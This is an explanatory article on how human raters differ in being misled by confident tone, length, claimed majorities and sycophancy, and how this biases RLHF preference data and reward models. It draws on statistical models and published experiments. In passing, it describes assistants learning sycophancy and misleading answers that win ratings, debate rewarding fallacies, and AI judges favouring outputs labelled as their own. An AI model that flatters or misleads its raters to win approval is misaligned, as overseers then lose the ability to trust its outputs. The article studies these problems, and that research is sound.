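# How much human raters differ in being misled, and what this does to preference data

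## What preference data are and how a rater can be misled

Preference data record which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged to be better. AI companies train assistants such as ChatGPT on them because nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer helpful or clear, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. The person who picks is called a rater, or in some papers an annotator, labeller or judge. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI established the standard version in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

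Language models now judge many of these comparisons in place of people, at far lower cost. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reports that preference data from models do about as well as data from people in academic experiments, but that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what share of the preference data used to train the newest models comes from people.

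A confident tone, extra length or a false argument can lead a rater to prefer the worse answer, and some raters may be more easily misled than others. If so, a company might get better data by choosing raters differently or by giving some raters' judgments more weight.

### One comparison from start to finish

A user asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is one correct line: no, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Answer B is four paragraphs long. It opens with "Yes, without question," gives the length of the solar year to four decimal places, recounts Pope Gregory XIII's calendar reform of 1582, and shows that 1900 is divisible by 4. B is wrong because it omits the exception for century years, but it looks as if more work went into it.

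A rater sees two answers side by side and marks which is better. Some companies have raters mark their choice on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, with no tie option. Even with the eight-point scale, training used only which answer the rater preferred, so a hesitant rater and a certain one who chose the same answer produced the same training data. A choice shows only that the rater thought one answer was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

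Suppose this rater picks B. The company stores the question with B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one, and collects many such records. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts. The company uses these records to train a reward model, a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that gives any question and answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and optimising for it too much makes the answers worse.

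At this stage the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and whatever it learned about long and confident answers affects its scores on every subject. Lambert lists excessive length, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) among the biases that pass easily from the data to the finished assistant. Direct preference optimisation, a shorter method, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. It has the same problem because it uses the same comparisons and, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the same formula linking choices to scores.

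### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about raters

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which began, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), as a way to rank competitors in sports. It gives every answer a score r and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the scores, training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the records. Suppose A currently leads by one point. A rater who picks A then adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so the label for B changes the scores more. With many labels on one pair, training settles on the lead at which the formula reproduces the observed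 split. If seven raters in ten choose the wrong answer B, B ends up with a lead of 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 7/3). Ten thousand more raters of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

The formula allows for mistakes, since the better answer sometimes loses, but not for differences between raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference in score follows a logistic distribution around its mean with a width fixed at 1, which treats every rater as equally discerning on every comparison. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential application, added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps every prediction at 95%, but the 10% is the same for every rater. The standard training objective also ignores the rater's identity, and Rezk et al. (2026) note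 in *PEBS* that the resulting reward model fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. Recovering the individual differences afterwards is hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater; that requires rankings of three or more answers.

The assumption is especially harmful where raters split evenly, because under the formula a 50–50 split means that the answers are equally good. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The leap-year pair is of the second kind, since the answers differ greatly in quality but only a rater who thinks of the century rule will notice. If all raters share a liking for some format, the problem is in one respect worse, because their choices can fit the formula perfectly.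 The fitted score then combines quality and format, and the choices alone don't show how much each contributes.

Uneven discernment can reverse a ranking even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. Xing's example has three answers, called X, Y and Z here, from best to worst. In one version, raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60%, and Y to Z 88%, because Z's faults are obvious next to Y but hard to spot next to X. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward model ranks the answers by total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, X wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and Y wins 128 of its 200, so the reward model ranks Y first.

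The one measurement here suggests that real data depart only slightly from the formula. Xing took public votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous language models, and looked for circular patterns (X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X) that no set of scores can reproduce. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, against the 2.5% expected from chance alone, a significant but small excess. The votes also pool different people and different questions, which can create circles without any lapse of attention. A second dataset, in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, shows clearer differences between individuals. The most sensitive person was six times as sensitive to the same gap as the least sensitive. Judging bars is very different from judging essays, but in this task the right answer was known and the same formula described the choices,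 so the variation is unlikely to reflect taste.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

Suppose ten raters see the leap-year pair; six choose A and four choose B. The four who chose B may have had very different reasons.

One of them knows the rule but hit the wrong button, and she would choose A if asked again tomorrow. This is random error, meaning mistakes that are independent from rater to rater and so cancel when a company pools many labels. Such mistakes move the split towards 50–50 without reversing the majority. But their independence is an assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state shifts during the work and changes the labels, in which case one person's inconsistency need not be random.

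Another rater would have caught the missing exception if B had been as short and plain as A, but the dates, the tidy division and the "without question" persuaded him. A misleading cue is anything that makes a worse answer look better, whether it is false (the division offered as proof) or merely irrelevant (the length). A rater's susceptibility is how far such a cue shifts their choices when the quality of the answers is held fixed. The statistical model in the next section is meant to isolate this quantity. If most raters lean the same way, they share a bias, and pooling their choices does not remove it.

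A third rater learned at school only that every fourth year is a leap year. She would choose B even if it consisted of the single word "Yes", because she doesn't know enough to see that it is wrong. Teaching her the missing fact would fix this. In practice, ignorance and susceptibility go together, because someone who cannot check the content has little besides tone and length to go by. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to vary the cue while keeping the content the same. Gaps in knowledge can also be common to most raters, and then they too produce a shared bias.

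The last of the four raters noticed that B gets the year wrong but chose it anyway, because he values the explanation and thinks a bare "no" teaches the user nothing. This is a difference in taste or values. The difference would be clearer if B's verdict were corrected and the history left in place. Both answers would then be right, and some raters would still prefer the short one and others the long one, without either group making a mistake. The original pair is less clear, because if the company told its raters to put accuracy first, his label is wrong by that standard, even if it is sincere. Label noise means labels that differ from the judgement the company wanted to record, so we can't count it without first specifying that judgement.

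Raters often disagree without any of them being mistaken, and researchers have studied these disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets and found that raters differed over how to organise a response, requests that come down to personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse. It also reports that the original release of the HelpSteer2 dataset left out samples with high disagreement. Such a filter removes differences of taste as well as mistakes.

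*Beyond Consensus* (2026), which covers annotation of all kinds, classifies disagreement differently, by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation within each. The division into four has a narrower purpose, to separate susceptibility from everything that resembles it, and it does not cover every label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who rate a routine greeting only because the task requires it, with no preference behind the rating, and raters who share the same values but interpret the word "helpful" differently. The second problem calls for better instructions, since replacing the raters would not fix it.

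### From good judges to "superjudges"

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, gave the fullest early statement of the idea that raters might differ in ability and that this might matter for AI safety. They expected people to answer wrongly because of biases, missing knowledge or the difficulty of a question. They also expected people to disagree for reasons other than answer quality, which is much the same distinction as the one between error and taste. Their main concern was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person declares a winner. Training then rewards whatever convinces the judge. They reasoned that this should favour the truth if the judge is good, but should encourage fallacies if the judge falls for them.

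Irving and Askell drew several questions for experiments from this. The first was whether good judges can be told from bad ones. They suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of experts, but warned that good filters might not exist and that a filter could introduce its own bias. The second was whether the ability to judge well carries over from one domain to another. They distinguished this ability from knowledge, which often fails to transfer, and thought that skill in weighing arguments might transfer better. The third was whether one could find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who had beaten professionals in forecasting tournaments. They also imagined a large workforce, perhaps tens of thousands of people, in which the better judges would get more weight or a supervisory role.

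Irving and Askell had almost no data, only a few informal debates. In one, even the layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the question and so took the liar for the honest debater. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions during it, and everyone who judged it identified the liar. This may mean that the set-up matters as much as the judge, but two anecdotes are weak evidence. Irving and Askell were also wary of simply adding more judges. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting, a majority does better than its members when each is right more often than not, and worse when each is more often wrong. The second case applies when seven raters in ten choose B.

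These questions have since become part of a government research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI for the British state, runs an initiative called the Alignment Project. *Cognitive Science*, one part of the project's agenda, credits Irving and Askell for the questions it lists under systematic human error. It assumes that the model has more expertise than the people rating it and that each output has a true quality one could in principle know, which rules out differences of taste.

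UK AISI asks whether training improves if a rater's confidence affects how much a label counts. A company could give less weight to single choices about which a rater felt unsure, or to all choices by raters who are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. In the leap-year pair, a rater who feels certain of B because B sounds certain would keep his full weight under the first scheme. He would lose some under the second only if someone had already checked his confidence against comparisons with known answers. UK AISI also asks whether more time or a discussion among raters would help. It notes that people who lack expertise can often judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and lists as an open question whether AI models give any signals that work as well.

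## A statistical model of raters who differ in susceptibility

The Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as equally discerning and has no term for a misleading cue. Giving each rater two numbers repairs both omissions. Let q be the gap in quality between two answers and c the strength of a cue that favours the worse one. Then

log-odds that rater i picks the better answer = a_i × q − b_i × c.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the logistic function σ turns them back into a probability. The rater's discernment, a_i, is how strongly a real difference in quality moves their choice, and b_i is their susceptibility. If every a_i is 1 and every b_i is 0, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Across a pool of raters, the mean of b_i measures the bias they share, and its standard deviation measures how much they differ. Because b_i and c affect choices only through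 their product, susceptibility has no natural unit, and a researcher has to pick one, such as the effect of 100 extra words.

Three of the four reasons for choosing the wrong answer about 1900 fit this model. An accidental choice needs no special parameter values, because a probability below 1 already allows for it. A rater persuaded by the cue has ordinary discernment and a high b_i. A rater who doesn't know the century rule has a discernment of zero or less on this question, because what they do know points to the wrong answer. The fourth reason, a taste for explanation, doesn't fit because it looks the same as susceptibility to length when accuracy is the standard.

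### Two pools with the same average accuracy

If the quality gap, the cue and everyone's discernment all equal 1, a rater with b = 0 picks the better answer with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and a rater with b = 2 does so with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. A pool split evenly between these two kinds of rater averages 0.50. A pool in which everyone has b = 1 has the same average, because the cue exactly offsets the quality gap and each rater is right with probability σ(0) = 0.50. A company that collects one label per comparison therefore sees an even split from either pool.

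If the company removes the susceptible half of the mixed pool, accuracy rises to 73%, and a majority of five independent raters from the remaining half is right about 88% of the time. Removing raters from the uniform pool doesn't help, because any half of it is still right 50% of the time, and so is any majority. The average error was the same in both pools, so it could not be used to detect this difference. The gain from selecting raters depends on the spread of b_i, which is 1 in the mixed pool and 0 in the uniform one. To improve accuracy in the uniform pool, the company would have to change the task, for example by stripping out the formatting or giving raters more time.

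The pools look different once the same people judge several such pairs. After 20 pairs, raters in the mixed pool form two groups, one with about 15 right and the other with about 5, while almost everyone in the uniform pool has about 10. Real pools presumably lie in between. If b_i is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a rater one standard deviation less susceptible than average is right 62% of the time on this pair, compared with 50% for a rater of average susceptibility.

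### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

A company that can't select its raters can still buy more labels. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) gives conditions under which this helps. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority then approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if p is below it. At p = 0.73, one rater is right 73% of the time, the majority in a group of five 88%, and the majority in a group of 25 over 99%. At p = 0.27, the same majorities are right 12% and under 1% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem also assumes one option is objectively correct, so it doesn't apply to differences of taste.

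The same holds when a company records the split between answers instead of the winner. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the average of m independent labels centres on p*, the share of the whole pool that prefers an answer, with a variance of p*(1 − p*)/m. If 30% of the pool would choose the better answer, the estimate centres on 30% with either ten labels or a thousand, and only its standard deviation changes, from 0.14 to 0.014. The paper calls p* the ground truth, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure what the pool prefers, but p* doesn't show which answer is better.

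Random error and shared bias usually occur in the same dataset, which makes the theorem easy to misapply. Suppose one pair in five has a strong cue, and raters are right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, or 70% overall. Applying the theorem to that average gives 84% accuracy for a majority of five and near-certainty for a huge group. But the theorem assumes independent mistakes, and these raters' mistakes are concentrated on the cued pairs. If mistakes are independent within each kind of pair, a majority of five would actually be right 79% of the time. A huge group would reach only 80%, because it would get every ordinary pair right and, since most raters are wrong on cued pairs, every cued pair wrong.

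This is one form of what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) call a fundamental tension between the independence and the competence of voters. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. In the example, the larger group is more reliable overall, but on the cued pairs, going from one rater to five lowers accuracy from 30% to 16%.

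To get around a shared bias, the company has to ask the raters a different question, one on which they are not misled. In the leap-year case, it could ask whether every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, which a rater can look up.

An assistant trained on the raters' choices learns to write the kinds of answers that win, so comparisons that mislead people can become much more common than they were in the original sample. A company that accepts a shared bias because it affects only, say, 5% of ordinary comparisons therefore can't assume that the error rate will stay low after training. Debate could tolerate a few such errors if its rules let the opposing side overturn a small fixed share of the human judgements. A claim would then stand only if its argument held up whichever judgements were overturned. Choosing the size of that share would require measuring how often the judgements are wrong,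 which requires right answers. On hard questions, only a slower and more expensive process, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, could supply these. The problem is worst for tasks without clear criteria for a good result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe human judgement on such tasks as systematically flawed and argue that research on AI alignment involves many of them.

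### Estimating the spread from trap items

A trap item is a test comparison in which one answer is known to be better and the other carries a misleading cue. Suppose a company gives every rater 20 trap items. The raters get 30% wrong on average, and the standard deviation of their observed error rates is 0.15. Some of that variation is luck, because even if every rater had a true error rate of 0.30, their observed error rates on 20 items would have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 / 20 = 0.0105, which is a standard deviation of 0.10.

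The correction is to subtract variances:

true variance = observed variance − sampling variance = 0.0225 − 0.0105 = 0.0120.

The true variance is 0.0120, and its square root gives a true spread of about 0.11. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts classical test theory to data labelling. In that theory, a test's reliability is the true share of the observed variance, which here is 0.0120 / 0.0225, or 53%. An observed spread of 0.10 would have been no evidence that raters differ, because error alone would produce a spread of about that size.

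Luck also makes selecting raters by their test scores look more effective than it is. If the error rates are roughly bell-shaped, the better-scoring half of these raters got about 18% of the items wrong, 12 percentage points below the average. Only 53% of that advantage reflects real differences in susceptibility, so the same people should get about 24% wrong on new trap items. Lengthening the test from 20 items to 80 would halve the standard deviation due to luck, to 5 percentage points.

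The estimated spread is also less certain when there are few raters. With the figures above, a 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 0.04 to 0.21 for 15 raters, and from about 0.08 to 0.14 for 100. All of this assumes that everyone sees the same items or items of equal difficulty. Otherwise, a rater who happens to get harder items will look more easily misled than the rest.

### Separating susceptibility from discernment

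A trap score mixes a_i and b_i. In the worked example, a rater with a = 1 and b = 1 gets half the traps right, and so does someone who sees no difference between the answers and guesses. To tell them apart, the experimenter also needs items in which the cue is on the better answer. There it helps, and the log-odds of a right choice become a_i × q + b_i × c. With the quality gap and the cue still at 1, the formula gives these accuracies:

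| Rater | a | b | Right when the cue is on the worse answer | Right when the cue is on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Mildly susceptible | 1 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Strongly susceptible | 1 | 2 | 27% | 95% |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Distrustful of the cue | 1 | −2 | 95% | 27% |

Psychologists make the same separation with signal detection theory, which splits performance into sensitivity (how well a person tells two things apart) and response bias (which answer they lean towards). Here, a hit means choosing the answer with the cue when it is better, and a false alarm means choosing it when it is worse. Half the difference between the log-odds of a hit and of a false alarm equals a_i × q, and half their sum equals b_i × c. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, follows the same logic but uses the full difference and a normal curve instead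 of a logistic one. An estimate of b_i combines two noisy scores, so it needs more items than a trap score to reach the same precision.

A test made only of traps is risky because a rater who distrusts the cue gets the best score, as the last row of the table shows. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) provides a real example. It reports that people recognised 84.7% of the AI-generated faces and 85.7% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI-generated faces but only 31.8% of the real ones, because it answered "AI" 86.9% of the time. A test with no real faces would have ranked it above the people. Among the people, sensitivity fell with age, while response bias stayed near zero from their twenties to their sixties. These are averages for age groups, however, so opposite biases among individuals may cancel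 out.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) separated sensitivity from response bias to evaluate a training course. The course showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so it might have just taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their response bias moved slightly towards "AI", by 0.12, but this shift was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to be real skill, though the result does not rule out a shift in bias.

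*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which is closer to preference data, applies signal detection to how people respond when an AI system's advice contradicts their first decision. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Someone who accepts all advice has a strong response bias and no sensitivity, even if their decisions look accurate because the advice is usually good. Where individual responses weren't available, the researchers inferred acceptance by comparing groups with and without advice. That comparison can show how far a group follows advice, but not how much its members differ.

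### Rater effects from educational testing

Exam boards have a similar problem with essay markers, and specialists in testing have long built statistical models of it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI output. For output n, criterion i and rater j, the log-odds of score k as against the next lower score are

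θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk,

where θ_n is the quality of the output, δ_i the difficulty of the criterion, ρ_j the severity of the rater, and τ_jk the rater's own threshold for score k. The thresholds identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale. The method works only if raters overlap on enough of the same material. Otherwise a harsh rater with good summaries looks the same as a lenient rater with poor ones.

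Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used 7-point ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries in an early OpenAI project on learning from human feedback. Three raters were mostly severe, three were consistently lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. On raw averages, a model called T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After adjustment for these rater differences, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and above the summaries written by people. The new ranking needs some caution because the researchers could not estimate a joint model and fitted each system separately, so the results may not share a common scale. They also had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

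Severity matters much less for preference data, because a rater who marks everything down by one point lowers both answers equally and still makes the same choice between them. *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring* (2015) describes methods based on direct comparison as intrinsically insensitive to this kind of bias. Susceptibility does not cancel out, because the cue is on only one answer. A rater-effect model for preference data therefore needs a term that, unlike the standard severity term, varies with both the rater and the features of the answers.

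Chew and colleagues compared differences between raters with other sources of error. Their data came from four people who judged, for 500 sentence pairs, whether one sentence follows from the other. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between labelling occasions. At the typical error rate of about 18%, a rater one standard deviation worse than average errs about 23% of the time, while an item one standard deviation harder than average raises the rate to about 32%. A company's choice of items would then affect its error rate more than its choice of raters.

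Four raters are too few to measure a spread with any precision, which limits that conclusion. The study also defined an error as a departure from the consensus, so a mistake shared by all four would not count. When Chew and colleagues instead counted a label as an error if its own rater rejected the reasoning behind it on review two months later, the result reversed, with a standard deviation of 1.19 between raters and 0.05 between items.

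Agreement between raters is no substitute for a right answer either. In the worked example, two raters with b = 0 agree 61% of the time, while two with b = 3 agree 79% of the time because the cue leads both to the same wrong answer. Estimating reliability from agreement is therefore risky. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because it can come from noise or from consistent differences in severity. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AISI, 2025) shows this with simulated data. A standard agreement measure fell below zero, but rose substantially once they removed each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement was consistent.

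### Estimating susceptibility from ordinary comparisons

Companies already hold many comparisons that were not designed as traps, and a statistical model could in principle estimate each rater's susceptibility from them. Dubois and colleagues give the closest published match to b_i. They model the log-odds of choosing the first of two answers as the sum of an effect for the pair of AI systems, the rater's general leaning towards the first position, and the difference in length multiplied by a slope for that rater. The slopes come from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are also estimated. A positive mean indicates that raters as a group prefer longer answers, and the spread determines how much selecting raters can gain. The model also improves estimates for raters with few labels by drawing them towards the group average. But it has no counterpart to a_i, and the demonstration used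 simulated choices by only two raters, one human and one AI, which is too few to reveal much about the spread.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model that allows for several cues at once. It assumes that each worker judges a given pair on quality with some probability and otherwise goes only by irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left. Each worker has their own weight for each feature. Under the formula a_i × q − b_i × c, a large enough quality gap outweighs the cue, so a rater with a = 1 and b = 2 goes from 27% accuracy to 95% when the gap rises from 1 to 5. Under the 2019 model, a worker who ignores quality half the time and weighs the cue just as heavily improves only from 43% to 56%. Trap items with very obvious faults would show which model fits people better.

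Bugakova and colleagues also tested how well their method recovers known values by simulating 100 workers who made about 40 comparisons each. The estimated quality scores correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, but the estimated weights that workers gave to the two irrelevant features correlated at only 0.50 and 0.47 with the true weights. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.92. The simulated workers followed the model exactly, which real workers would not do. Forty ordinary comparisons per worker therefore seem too few to identify who is susceptible, even if they are enough to rank the items.

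Raters can also differ in bias when the average effect is close to zero. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models scored sets of story ideas that they and the other models had picked from a common list. Without labels, the judges showed no significant average preference for their own sets, but the preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a 7-point scale. When the researchers labelled sets as the judge's own or another model's, whether truthfully or not, all ten judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average. Choosing a different judge could remove much of the unlabelled preference, but none of the ten was free of the label bias. The judges were AI models, so the figures don't apply to people.

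In ordinary data, cues and quality also tend to be correlated, which makes b_i hard to estimate however many labels there are. Longer answers, for example, are often better because they contain more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset of human judgements on outputs of deliberately varied quality, the better outputs were also much longer. To estimate the role of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, and asked some of the same people to judge again. Under their assumptions, about 66% of the original preference for the better output, measured from the 50% expected by chance, was associated with length. They caution that this is not necessarily a length bias, since some of what makes an answer good may be inseparable from its length.

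## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in front of raters

An experimenter can separate the effect of a cue from the effect of quality by showing people the same answers with the cue added, removed or moved from one answer to the other. If nothing else changes, any shift in their choices is due to the cue. Several of the best-known experiments of this kind are from 2023 and 2024. The models that wrote the answers are now well out of date, so the error rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but people's preference for a confident tone has presumably changed less.

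### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. Five language models answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions. For some requests, the researchers added an instruction hidden from the raters. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to sound cautious and uncertain. Paid participants recruited through the research platform Prolific then marked the errors in each answer. They were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. For comparison, the researchers marked the errors in 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

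| Tone | Factual error: workers | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: workers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The workers judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. In cautious answers, the workers found factual errors a little over half as often as the researchers did, and in assertive answers about a tenth as often.

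Four people rated each answer and the researchers took the most common verdict, which makes the workers look less observant than they were individually. If raters are independent and never flag a correct answer, the pooled rates imply that a single worker noticed roughly 55% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 30% in answers written with no instruction about tone, and a little under 20% in assertive ones. Tone still has a large effect by this estimate. But workers also missed most of the errors in answers written with no instruction about tone, so much of the problem is that they are poor at spotting errors, which a plainer style would not fix.

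The cautious instruction changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% with no instruction. The researchers' own labels are meant to correct for such differences in true accuracy, but Hosking and colleagues concede that these labels are not strictly unbiased. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the experiment's five styles, each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around ten points.

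The other two styles used simple and complex language. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones, while the workers' estimates hardly differed (5.1% and 4.4%). Complex language therefore did not hide factual errors the way confidence did. A separate group of workers gave overall quality scores, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or better answers may have seemed more assertive. Hosking and colleagues report 7,200 annotations but not how many people made them, and their results are averages over all raters.

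### Position, length and a claimed majority

A cleaner manipulation leaves the text of both answers unchanged. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mainly tested AI judges but ran some of the same tests on people. Each test used 75 experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 15 pairs of answers twice. In the position test, the two answers swapped places the second time. In the bandwagon test, workers saw a made-up statistic that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, and the second time it favoured the other. The distraction test did the same with an irrelevant remark, such as that one of the systems likes to eat apples and oranges.

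Koo and colleagues give 25% as the rate expected from random choice, which implies that they counted a pair as biased if the worker followed the cue both times. On average, workers did so on 47% of pairs in the bandwagon test and 35% in the distraction test. Uncertainty alone cannot produce either figure, because a rater who ignores the cue has at most a 25% chance of picking A once and B once in the order that matches it. If all the workers were alike and the answers equally good, the 47% would mean that workers picked the claimed favourite in 69% of their individual choices.

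Following a majority can be reasonable. A genuine statistic of this kind would be good evidence, especially for someone who can't tell which answer is better. This one misled workers only because the researchers had invented it. The remark about apples is harder to defend as evidence, though some workers may have taken any sentence about one system as a hint.

The result for position was 20%. This is below the rate for random choice, but a rater who judged only the content would score close to zero. To distinguish a preference for one position from inconsistency, we would need to know how often workers twice chose the answer shown first and how often they twice chose the answer shown second. For human raters, Koo and colleagues published only the larger of these two rates.

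*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested position on a much larger scale. Workers in India made about 90,000 judgements of answers in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each item. The researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. They note that this contrasts with earlier findings by Wu and Aji. Position seems to have mattered little, but the result is weaker evidence about individual raters, because each verdict was the majority of three and one rater can switch sides without changing it.

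Koo and colleagues used the choices from their position test to check whether raters leaned towards longer or shorter answers. They reported whichever leaning was stronger, and it was 52%, close to an even split. In PARIKSHA, the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time, and its advantage grew with the difference in length until the difference passed about 100 words. Watts and colleagues call this a slight bias and suspect that the very long answers contained gibberish, but up to that point the longer answers may have been better. The rewriting experiment in JudgmentBench is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the length of the answers, which neither of the other studies did.

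### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found in existing preference data that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. They also had people choose between correct answers and sycophantic ones written to be convincing, and report that people preferred the sycophantic answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

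The second finding is closer to a trap item because one answer is known to be correct. But it does not isolate susceptibility, since a rater who shares the misconception would prefer the wrong answer however badly it was written. Identifying these raters would require a second version of each wrong answer that makes the same claim but argues it poorly.

Later work has weakened the first finding somewhat. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in Chatbot Arena and two other preference datasets were slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so raters who preferred agreement in those cases were not making a mistake. The paper also cites a study of four preference datasets by Cheng and colleagues, in which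 sycophancy was slightly more common in the preferred answers.

People may respond more strongly when they are the ones being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which participants talked to sycophantic models themselves. They rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and they trusted the sycophantic models more, considered them less biased and were more willing to use them again. Hired raters usually read a stranger's conversation and have less reason to enjoy the agreement, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. How much this cue misleads raters may therefore depend on their role as well as on who they are.

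### An AI answer that is usually right

Raters often know, or assume, that the model they are judging is good. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people who lack the expertise to check the answer. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban (an invented language). Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

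In the first study, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each. For each question, they gave a first guess with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. The researchers had collected the model's answers beforehand, and three were right and one was wrong. When the model's answer was right, participants' log-odds moved towards it by 1.51 on average, enough to take someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, they still moved towards it by 0.80, enough to go from 50% to 69%. On the question the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants ended up right, but this slightly overstates their resistance, because in 20 of those cases GPT-3.5's replies had supported the correct answer.

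Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This reduced the average shift towards the model's answer from 1.60 to 1.07 but did not significantly change overall accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, it improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong.

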